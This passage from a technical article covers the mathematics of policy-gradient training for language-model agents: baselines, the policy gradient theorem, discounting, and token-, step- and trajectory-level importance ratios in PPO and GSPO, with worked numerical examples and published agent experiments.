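Williams sketched another derivation, which treats each reward as the end of its own episode, with all of these overlapping episodes starting at step 0. The reward $r_k$ then multiplies only the scores of steps $0$ to $k$. Adding up the episodes gives the score at step $t$ a total weight of $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{T-1}$, which is $G_t$.

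The contribution of earlier rewards to the gradient estimate averages to zero over many attempts, but it need not be zero in a single attempt. Suppose the agent guesses, earns 0.2, and then chooses between two edits with equal probability, so that the score for the edit is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. Keeping the 0.2 would add either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ to the gradient estimate. Jang (2026) argues in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to remarks about training language models, that the return-to-go therefore has lower variance than the full return when rewards arrive along the way.

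Removing the earlier rewards usually makes the estimate less noisy, but this isn't guaranteed. With a reward for progress, the full return is $m_T - m_0$ and the return-to-go is $m_T - m_t$. If most attempts swing up and down and finish close to where they started, the full return stays near zero while the return-to-go varies with $m_t$. The earlier rewards cancel the later ones in this case, so removing them makes the estimate noisier. With a terminal reward, as Jang points out, removing them has no effect, since $G_t = R(\tau)$ at every step.

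### 5. A baseline leaves the average unchanged

Because the average score is zero, one can also subtract any function $b$ of the state from the return-to-go. The subtracted part has the expectation

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, b(s_t)\big] = \sum_s d_t(s)\, b(s) \underbrace{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}_{=\,0} = 0.$$

The function $b$ is a *baseline*. Williams requires it to be independent of the action, given the parameters and the input. An average over earlier attempts meets this condition if it leaves out the current one. If the baseline in the example instead depended on the action, with a value of 0.8 after inspecting and 0.5 after guessing, the average update would be zero even though inspecting is better.

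A good baseline can greatly reduce noise. Without one, the expected update to $\ell$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ when the agent inspects and $-0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$ when it guesses. These average to 0.075, but a batch of mostly guesses would make guessing more likely. With a baseline of 0.65, the expected return at the start, the expected updates become $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$ and $-0.5 \times (-0.15) = 0.075$. Both now equal the correct gradient, and the remaining noise comes only from the second step.

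Williams described the same effect for a single choice between two actions with positive rewards. Without a baseline, learning is a biased random walk that can end at the worse action, whereas a baseline anywhere between the two rewards makes every update move towards the better one. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another, and the baseline that minimises variance is not the average reward.

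The standard choice is the value $V(s_t)$, the expected return-to-go from the state. Averaged over everything that can happen after $a_t$, the return-to-go $G_t$ becomes the action value $Q(s_t, a_t)$, and $Q - V$ is the advantage $A$. This gives the step-level policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_t,\; a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

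The values also depend on how many steps remain, but a state that contains the full history already determines the step number. In practice $A$ is unknown, so the system has to estimate it from sampled returns or with a critic.

### The policy gradient theorem

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave this result its general form, the *policy gradient theorem*. For the undiscounted return it is

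$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_s d_t(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a).$$

It agrees with the formula above because $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta$ and subtracting $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$ does not change the gradient. Sutton and colleagues emphasise that the derivative of the state distribution does not appear in the formula. A system can therefore estimate the gradient from the states that the current policy visits.

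Their proof does not go through trajectories. It starts from $V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_t(s,a)$, where the subscript on the values marks the step, and applies the product rule:

$$\nabla V_t(s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_t(s,a) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \nabla V_{t+1}(s').$$

The sum with $\nabla \pi_\theta$ is the effect of changing the policy in $s$. The remaining term is the gradient at the next step, averaged over the states the agent might reach. Applying the same equation to $\nabla V_{t+1}$, $\nabla V_{t+2}$, and so on to the end produces one sum with $\nabla \pi_\theta$ per step, with each state weighted by the probability of reaching it at that step. If the initial state is drawn from $\rho_0$, those probabilities are the distributions $d_t$.

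### Immediate rewards in the objective, future rewards in the gradient

The objective adds up immediate rewards $r(s,a)$, but its gradient weights each action by $Q(s,a)$, which includes every later reward. This is because an action affects $J$ both through its own reward and through the states that it makes more or less likely later on. Differentiating the step form with the product rule shows the two effects separately:

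$$\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_t \sum_s d_t(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)}_{\text{changed actions, same states}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \sum_s \nabla d_t(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)}_{\text{changed states, same actions}}.$$

In the inspect-or-guess task, each step's expected reward is a simple function of $p$. At $\ell = 0$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\ell$ is $p(1-p) = 0.25$.

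| Term of the objective | Expected reward | Derivative with respect to $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | $0.2\,(1-p)$ | $-0.2 \times 0.25 = -0.05$ |
| Step 1 | $0.8\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)$ | $0.5 \times 0.25 = +0.125$ |
| Total | $0.5 + 0.3\,p$ | $+0.075$ |

The first step's own reward contributes $-0.05$, since inspecting gives up the chance of an immediate 0.2. The changed state distribution contributes $+0.125$, since the agent more often reaches the second step having read the log. The policy gradient theorem gives the same total from the action values at the first step:

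$$0.25 \times \big(Q(\text{inspect}) - Q(\text{guess})\big) = 0.25 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.075.$$

The theorem has no $\nabla d_t$ because it groups the same quantities differently. The 0.125 appears under step 1 in the step form, where the reward arrives, but under step 0 in the theorem, where the agent made the choice that led to it. Each $Q$ includes all the effects of one action, including its effect on which states come later. A method that weighted the first action only by its immediate reward would compute $-0.05$ and train the agent to guess.

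With a terminal reward, every action before the last one affects $J$ only through later states. In the earlier example, a coding agent runs a faulty script with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses. It succeeds 90% of the time after running the script and 40% of the time after guessing. The derivative of $J$ with respect to the logit for running the script is therefore $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.9 - 0.4) = 0.08$.

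### The exact gain from a new policy

A gradient describes what happens for a very small change in the parameters. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a formula that holds for a change of any size, the *performance-difference lemma*. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, its undiscounted form is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_t^{\pi'},\; a_t \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

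The gain equals the sum of the old policy's advantages over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. Kakade and Langford's discounted version averages the advantages over a discounted state distribution. That distribution includes a factor of $1-\gamma$ to make its probabilities sum to 1, so the lemma multiplies the average by $1/(1-\gamma)$ to compensate.

The proof is another telescoping sum, this time of $r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$ along a trajectory of the new policy $\pi'$, with $V^\pi(s_T) = 0$. The intermediate values cancel, leaving $R(\tau) - V^\pi(s_0)$. On average this is $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$, because both policies start from the same distribution of tasks. For a given state and action, $r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ averages to $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$, so each term of the sum averages to the old policy's advantage.

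Suppose a new policy inspects with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 and also makes better use of the log, so that the expected reward after inspecting rises from 0.8 to 0.9. At the first step, the old policy's advantages are $0.15$ for inspecting and $-0.15$ for guessing, so their average under the new policy is $0.9 \times 0.15 - 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.12$. At the second step, the new policy gains 0.1 in the state after inspecting and reaches that state 90% of the time, which adds 0.09. The total gain of 0.21 matches the direct calculation, in which $J$ rises from 0.65 to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$. The old policy reaches the state after inspecting only 50% of the time, so using its state frequencies would have added 0.05 for the second step and given a total of 0.17.

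Evaluating the lemma's right-hand side requires states from the new policy, which the training system doesn't have until it has made the update. The lemma implies, however, that the gradient requires only the old policy's states. Let the new policy have parameters $\theta'$. When we differentiate the right-hand side at $\theta' = \theta$, the product rule gives a term in which $\nabla d_t$ multiplies $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)$. That sum is zero because a policy's average advantage over itself is zero in every state. The remaining term, which contains $\nabla \pi_\theta$, is the policy gradient. Ignoring the change in states therefore causes no error for an infinitesimal update with the correct advantages, but methods that keep the states fixed over larger policy changes need further justification.

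For an update of finite size, the changes in states and in actions interact. Kakade and Langford study a policy that, at each step, follows the candidate $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. In the example, the gain from such a mixture is

$$0.17\,\alpha + 0.04\,\alpha^2.$$

We compute the linear part from the old policy's states. The quadratic part arises because the agent more often reaches the state that follows inspecting and also does better there. It is positive here, but in other tasks it can be negative and large enough to cancel the gain. Kakade and Langford derive a value of $\alpha$ that guarantees an improvement, but it can be tiny. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and an average advantage of 0.1 (on their scale, which multiplies all values by $1-\gamma$), $\alpha$ is $0.01 \times 0.1 / 4 = 0.00025$.

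The gradient also gives little weight to states that the current policy rarely visits. Kakade and Langford call the difference between the states the current policy visits and those the best policy visits a "measure mismatch". One of their examples is a corridor of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero, even though the best policy reaches the goal quickly. The estimate is likewise zero for a coding agent with a terminal reward of 0 or 1 when none of its attempts fixes the bug.

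### Discounting and the missing factor

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the objective is $J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big]$. The five moves work as before, and after the removal of earlier rewards the weight on the score at step $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^k r_k = \gamma^t \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

The sum on the right discounts later rewards relative to the time of the action, and its average for a given state and action is the discounted action value $Q_\gamma$. The exact gradient also has the factor in front:

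$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q_\gamma(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

Implementations often keep the discount inside $Q_\gamma$ but leave out $\gamma^t$. This factor is easy to miss in Sutton and colleagues' theorem because they include it in their definition of the state distribution, as a discounted weighting of the states. But running the agent yields states without that weighting. Shen and colleagues drop the factor in their derivation. They define $R(\tau)$ with rewards discounted from the start of the trajectory and subtract the earlier rewards, which should leave $\gamma^t G_t$ under their discounted definition of $G_t$. Their formula has $G_t$ instead, so it equals the gradient of their stated objective only when $\gamma = 1$.

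*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) studies methods that train a critic alongside the policy and rescale the gradient according to how the parameters affect the action probabilities. Several of these methods were said to give unbiased gradient estimates for the discounted objective, but the missing $\gamma^t$ made them biased. Thomas showed that, for a class of tasks that never end, they instead follow the gradient of the average reward per step. This result doesn't hold for tasks that end, because in the long run the agent is always in the end state and the average reward is zero. Thomas also derived versions with the correct factor, but recommended them only where maximising the discounted return is essential.

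That left open whether, in tasks that end, the shortened update is the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that in general it isn't the gradient of any function. In their counterexample the agent must make two correct choices in a row to earn a reward of 1, and each choice has its own logit, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the probability of a correct choice, the two components of the update are

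$$F_1 = \gamma\, \sigma'(\theta_1)\, \sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\, \sigma'(\theta_2).$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, $\partial F_1/\partial\theta_2$ would equal $\partial F_2/\partial\theta_1$. They differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive whenever $\gamma < 1$. With both logits at 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the undiscounted gradient is $(0.125, 0.125)$ and the exact discounted gradient is $(0.1125, 0.1125)$. The shortened update is $(0.1125, 0.125)$, which discounts the reward for the first choice but not for the second.

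An update that isn't a gradient can still lead to a good policy, but Nota and Thomas also constructed a task where it leads to the worst one. A single parameter controls the choice between two actions in every state. At the first choice, the reward is $+1$ for action A and $-1$ for action B. At the second, it is $-2$ for A and $+2$ for B, followed by $+100$ after A or $-100$ after B. With $\gamma = 0$, the update credits each choice only with its immediate reward. The $+2$ for B at the second choice outweighs the $+1$ for A at the first, so the update always moves towards B. The agent ends up with a return of $-99$, whereas always choosing A would give $+99$. B is also the worst choice for the discounted objective, which with $\gamma = 0$ consists of the first reward alone. If the update included the factor $\gamma^t$, which is zero at the second choice, the agent would learn to choose A.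 Nota and Thomas note that similar examples can be built for $\gamma$ of 0.99 or higher when tasks are long, and that any neural network shares parameters between states.

Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, which many developers use to train language models. All eight left out an explicit $\gamma^t$, and only one of the papers mentioned that this departs from the exact gradient. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas clarify that their theorem covers only the plain update. PPO, for example, repeatedly optimises a separate objective on a fixed batch of data, and the theorem does not rule out that each such objective has a gradient. Methods without the factor have worked well in practice, but Nota and Thomas consider the reason an open question.

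Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, offers a partial answer by treating the shortened update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. The undiscounted objective can also take the form

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s w_\gamma(s)\, V_\gamma(s), \qquad w_\gamma(s) = d_0(s) + (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} d_t(s),$$

where $V_\gamma$ is the discounted value. The shortened update equals $\sum_s w_\gamma(s)\, \nabla V_\gamma(s)$, so it leaves out the effect of the policy on the weights $w_\gamma$. The starting distribution $d_0$ does not depend on the policy, and all the other terms carry the factor $1-\gamma$, so the error is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. In the task with two correct choices, the error is $0.125 - 0.1125 = 0.0125$ in the first component, which is exactly $0.125 \times (1-\gamma)$.

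Nota also proves that if $\gamma$ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the learning rate falls, the gradient of the undiscounted objective goes to zero, as it would under ordinary gradient ascent. The proof assumes a smoothness condition that standard neural networks rarely satisfy. The constant in the error bound also grows with the number of possible states, which is enormous when a state is a whole history of text. The result supports a $\gamma$ close to 1, but it doesn't show how close $\gamma$ needs to be for a language-model agent.

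Many developers of language-model agents avoid the issue by setting $\gamma = 1$. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on puzzles and web shopping, defines the objective as the expected return and writes its gradient as a sum of scores times advantages, with no discount factor. Such tasks end at the latest when the agent reaches its step limit, so the undiscounted sum is finite. The sum also counts a late success as much as an early one, and developers who prefer shorter attempts can add an explicit length penalty, as Golubev and colleagues did. Because the factor $\gamma^t$ is always 1, the shortened update is the exact gradient.

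For agents with a terminal reward, leaving out $\gamma^t$ would be particularly harmful. Suppose every attempt takes 300 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$. In the exact discounted gradient, the score at step $t$ has the weight $\gamma^t \times \gamma^{299-t} R = \gamma^{299} R$, which is the same at every step, so discounting only rescales the gradient. Without $\gamma^t$, the weight is $\gamma^{299-t} R$, and the first action counts about 5% as much as the last. The update would then give little weight to early decisions, such as which file to open. However, discounting also reduces the noise from events long after an action. An agent trained with $\gamma = 1$ has to get that reduction from its baseline or advantage estimates.

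## Tokens, steps or whole trajectories as the unit of action

The step-level policy gradient treats a complete action as one choice, although the model writes it token by token. A training system could also treat each token or the whole trajectory as one action. The exact gradient of the undiscounted return is the same in all three cases. The unit of action matters when the system trains on text that a slightly older version of the policy wrote, which is standard practice.

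### Token scores add up to the action's score

Write $a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,L}$ for the $L$ tokens of action $a_t$, and $h_{t,i}$ for everything the model has in front of it when it writes token $i$: the state $s_t$ and the first $i-1$ tokens of the action. The probability of the action is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the gradient of that logarithm:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_{t,i}), \qquad \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_{t,i}).$$

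The score of an action is therefore the sum of the scores of its tokens, including the token that ends it. Text from the environment has no score, so training code usually marks the model's own tokens with a 1 and all others with a 0, and sums only over the tokens marked 1.

With a terminal reward and no baseline, the token and step estimators agree on every sample, because both multiply every token's score by the same $R(\tau)$. Their variance can grow quadratically with the length of the text, since the variance of a sum of $n$ terms includes $n(n-1)/2$ covariances, but this growth is the same whether the actions are tokens or steps. Jang had said on a podcast that treating a response as many small actions causes the quadratic growth, and later corrected the claim.

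The two descriptions also agree on average when the weights are exact advantages. Suppose the agent in the inspect-or-guess task inspects the log by writing two tokens, "cat" with probability 0.625 and then "log" with probability 0.8, so it inspects with probability 0.5, as before. Any other command counts as a guess. The expected return is 0.65 before the first token, $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$ after "cat", and 0.8 after "log". The two tokens have advantages of 0.09 and 0.06, which add up to 0.15, the advantage of inspecting.

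This holds for any action, because the values between tokens telescope. Multiplying the sum of the token scores by the sum of the token advantages $A_{t,i}$ gives $L^2$ products, but those that pair one token's score with another token's advantage average to zero. If the advantage belongs to the later token, it averages to zero whatever came before. If it belongs to the earlier token, it is already fixed when the model writes the later one, whose score averages to zero. What remains is each token's score times its own advantage:

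$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_{t,i})\, A_{t,i}\right].$$

Ren and colleagues state that the returns are equal only if the rewards and the stopping rule are the same and $\gamma = 1$. Discounting makes the returns differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$ applied per token instead of per step, a 200-token action shrinks later rewards to about 0.13 of their value, so the agent gets a higher return by writing less.

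### Learning from an older policy's data

Trajectories take a long time to collect, so training systems usually split each batch into several mini-batches and update the model after each one. From the second update on, the data comes from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. An average over the new policy's actions can still be computed from the old policy's actions by reweighting them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[f(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, f(a)\right].$$

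The fraction is the *importance ratio*. An action that the new policy takes twice as often as the old one counts double. We can form such a ratio for one token ($w_{t,i}$), for a complete action ($w_t$) or for a trajectory. The environment's probabilities cancel in the last case, so the larger ratios are products of the smaller ones:

$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \prod_{i=1}^{L} w_{t,i}.$$

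The importance ratio for a whole trajectory corrects for every change in behaviour between the old policy and the new one. A step ratio corrects for the change in the action's probability, but leaves the distribution of states as it was under the old policy. A token ratio corrects only for the change in the next token's probability, so it leaves both the states and the earlier tokens of the same action uncorrected.

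*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) limits how far the policy can profit from moving away from the old one. For a ratio $w$ and an estimated advantage $\hat{A}$, it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(w \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(w, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}\big),$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range by the nearest limit. The gradient of $w$ is $w$ times the score, so without clipping the score has the weight $w\hat{A}$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, the objective is constant at $1.2\hat{A}$ and the gradient is zero. The same happens once a bad action's ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping doesn't act in the opposite direction: a bad action that has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.3, still gets its full correction.

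Suppose now that a trajectory has 20 steps of 200 tokens each, and that an update has raised every token's probability by 1%.

| One ratio per | Value | What still comes from the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.01 | States and earlier tokens of the action |
| Step | $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$ | States |
| Trajectory | $1.01^{4000} \approx 2 \times 10^{17}$ | Nothing |

Suppose a step has 200 tokens, each with a probability ratio of 1.01, so that the step ratio, their product, is about 7.3. If the advantage is positive, clipping at 1.2 leaves the gradient of every token intact when applied to token ratios, but removes the gradient of the whole step when applied to the step ratio. If the advantage is negative, nothing is clipped, and the step ratio multiplies the score by 7.3, while the token ratios multiply it by 1.01. To keep the step ratio below 1.2, the token ratios would have to average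 less than about 1.0009.

In practice, some token ratios are above 1 and others are below it. If the logarithms of the 200 token ratios varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, about two thirds of step ratios would lie between 0.87 and 1.15. But an update that reinforces an action tends to raise the probabilities of its tokens together, so the changes can build up.

### Averaging the ratio over a sequence

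Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, avoid the huge products by taking a root. Their method, GSPO, gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the example above, $s$ is 1.01 for a step and for the trajectory. The clip range has to be much narrower to have any effect: Zheng, Liu and colleagues used 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. The upper limit allows the probability of a 200-token response to grow by about 8%, and that of a 10,000-token response to grow by a factor of about 55.

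Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that token ratios are unsound because the system draws only one sample from each next-token distribution, and that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. The first argument is weak because a single reweighted sample is noisy but unbiased for the next token, and training averages over many such samples. Token ratios are biased because they don't correct for the probability of the earlier text. The second argument implies that an agent rewarded only at the end of a trajectory would need one ratio for the whole trajectory, not one per step.

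The experiment compared GSPO with GRPO by training a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model on mathematics and programming, with four mini-batches per batch. GSPO scored higher than GRPO for the same computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. After one update, about 10% of the experts selected for the same text had changed, which made the token ratios jump. GRPO needed an additional technique, Routing Replay, which reuses the earlier selection of experts, while GSPO trained stably without it.

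A geometric mean measures how far the policy has moved but doesn't correct for the move. In the example, the correct weight for a step would be 7.3, not 1.01. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the weight matters by training the same kind of 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GSPO's clipping, once with the ratio as a weight and once without it. The two learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from which responses it excludes. The overlap is also consistent with the size of the ratios, since geometric means of this kind stay very close to 1 and multiplying by them changes little.

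For agents, using one ratio for everything the model wrote has another drawback: a change in one step can stop the reinforcement of every step. If only one step in the 4,000-token trajectory has changed, again by 1% per token, the geometric mean over the trajectory is about 1.0005. This is just above GSPO's limit, so a positive advantage would no longer reinforce any of the 20 steps. With a geometric mean per step, only the changed step would no longer be reinforced. *HISPO* (2026) similarly objects that GSPO treats long reasoning as one unit without distinguishing its segments. The GSPO paper offers a variant for multi-step training that lets each token have its own advantage but keeps the single ratio.

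### Two bounds on what a ratio leaves out

How much can go wrong when the states, or the earlier tokens, come from the old policy? Ren and colleagues answer with two theorems in *Multiscale Policy Optimization*. They take the performance-difference lemma for an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$ and replace the new policy's states with the old policy's, which gives the step objective

$$S_{\text{step}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_t^{\pi},\; a_t \sim \pi'}\big[A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (w_t - 1)\, A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

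The first theorem bounds the resulting error. Let $\alpha_{\text{step}}$ be the largest *total variation distance* between the two policies' action distributions in any state. This distance is the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof has three parts:

- Both policies start from the same tasks and face the same environment, so their state distributions move apart by at most $\alpha_{\text{step}}$ per step. At step $t$ the distance is at most $t\,\alpha_{\text{step}}$.
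- Since the old policy's average advantage over itself is zero, the average under the new policy can be at most $2A_{\max}\alpha_{\text{step}}$ in size, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage in absolute value.
- The error at step $t$ is at most twice the first quantity times the second, or $4A_{\max}\,t\,\alpha_{\text{step}}^2$.

Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; S_{\text{step}} - 2A_{\max}\, T(T-1)\, \alpha_{\text{step}}^2.$$

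If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better. With $T = 1$ the penalty disappears, because no later state can change.

The second theorem concerns token ratios. Let $S_{\text{token}}$ be the corresponding objective with token ratios and exact token advantages, $\alpha_{\text{token}}$ the largest distance between the policies' next-token distributions, $A_{\max}^{\text{token}}$ the largest token advantage in absolute value, and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length of an action. Then

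$$|S_{\text{step}} - S_{\text{token}}| \;\le\; 2T A_{\max}^{\text{token}}\, L_{\max}(L_{\max} - 1)\, \alpha_{\text{token}}^2.$$

The proof uses the same argument as the first, but within a step and with partly written actions in place of states. A guarantee based on the token objective has to subtract this penalty as well as the first.

An example that Ren and colleagues use for a related result shows where the difference comes from. Suppose an action consists of two quotation marks, each single or double. The return is $+1$ if they match and $-1$ if they don't, and the old policy chooses each mark at random. The new policy chooses a double mark with probability 0.6 both times. The marks now match with probability $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, so the expected return rises from 0 to 0.04. The step objective gives exactly 0.04, but the token objective gives 0 because it evaluates the second mark as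 if the first were still equally likely to be single or double, in which case preferring double marks doesn't change the expected return. The theorem's bound for this case is $2 \times 1 \times 2 \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$, so the bound can be reached.

The penalties become large for longer tasks. Ren and colleagues also express the bounds through the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one. For a task with returns between 0 and 1 and 20 steps of 200 tokens each, a KL divergence of at most 0.000001 for every token means at most 0.0002 for a step. The first penalty is then $20 \times 19 \times 0.0002 = 0.076$, and the further penalty for token ratios is $20 \times 199 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.80$. The theorem would therefore guarantee an improvement only if the gain in the token objective were more than 0.87.

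The penalties are worst cases, so they don't show that token ratios do this much damage. Their relative size also depends on how one compares the distances. The distance for a step can be as much as $L_{\max}$ times the distance for a token, in which case the further penalty is only about $1/(T-1)$ of the first, or 5% with 20 steps. The two objectives can also differ for the same policy, so a smaller penalty doesn't imply a larger gain. Ren and colleagues say that they compare certified worst-case penalties, not achieved improvements.

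The theorems also assume a fixed number of steps and exact advantages, conditions that training doesn't meet, although an extension covers estimated advantages by adding another penalty. The distances are maxima over all possible histories, including ones the agent never reaches, so nobody can measure them in a training run. PPO's clipping doesn't enforce a limit on them, since it only removes the gradient for some sampled actions. Both objectives are exact averages, but in practice the system estimates them from a limited number of samples, and a product of hundreds of ratios can make the estimate very noisy.

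### When token ratios are accurate enough

Five months after the GSPO paper, several of its authors published an argument in favour of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as $1 + \delta_i$ and expand the product for the whole response:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} (1 + \delta_i) = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \delta_i + \text{terms such as } \delta_i \delta_j.$$

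If the products $\delta_i \delta_j$ are negligible, the gradient of the whole ratio is the sum of the gradients of the token ratios, so the token objective is a first-order approximation to the sequence objective. The same algebra applies to the tokens of a single step. Ren and colleagues prove that when every token of an action has the same fixed advantage estimate, the token and step objectives have the same gradient at the old policy and diverge only as the policy moves away from it.

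The approximation holds only if the token-level changes $\delta_i$ are small both individually and when summed over the response. With 200 tokens and $\delta_i = 0.0005$ for each, the approximation gives 1.100 and the exact product is 1.105. With $\delta_i = 0.01$, it gives 3, but the exact product is 7.3. Long actions therefore need smaller updates or fresher data.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the ratios move away from 1. One is *staleness*, which means that the model has been updated since it generated the text. The other is that one program usually generates the text and another computes the gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, the two programs may also select different experts. Routing Replay reduces these differences, but it changes the policy being trained because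 the model no longer selects its own experts freely.

The team tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time. When each batch was used for only one update, the plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and Routing Replay to remain stable. These results support token ratios when the data is fresh. However, the experiments gave each response a single reward and did not compare token ratios with step ratios in an agent.

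### Experiments with agents

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) compared all three units of action on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes and runs Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Its method, LOOP, needs no critic. It compares each attempt's return with the average return of the other attempts at the same task and gives every token of the attempt the resulting advantage. LOOP then applies PPO's clipping to a probability ratio computed per trajectory, per step or per token. Token ratios performed best. The paper's explanation is that, with a trajectory ratio, a large change in one token's probability can stop the update for the whole trajectory, while token clipping removes only that token from the update.

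A newer method, CANOPY, has overtaken LOOP on this benchmark and scores highest among the trained agents compared in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026). Comparing LOOP's token, step and trajectory versions is still useful because all three give every token of an attempt the same advantage, so a difference between their results reflects the ratio and the clipping.

Step ratios worked better in other experiments. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine in at most three steps. They used each batch of 512 for two updates. In one failed run with token ratios, the share of valid tool calls collapsed after about 250 updates, the gradient exploded, and the success rate fell. Most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search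 command. Using the geometric mean of the token ratios in each step reduced the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but the success rate still dropped sharply at times. In a separate comparison, the model learned faster and reached a higher final success rate with step ratios than with one ratio for the whole sequence.

Switching from token to step ratios in this experiment also changed the advantages. PPO's critic estimates a separate advantage for each token, but sharing one geometric-mean ratio across a step effectively replaces those estimates with their average. This happens even at the old policy, where all the ratios equal 1. The greater stability could therefore come from smoother advantages as well as from the step ratio itself.

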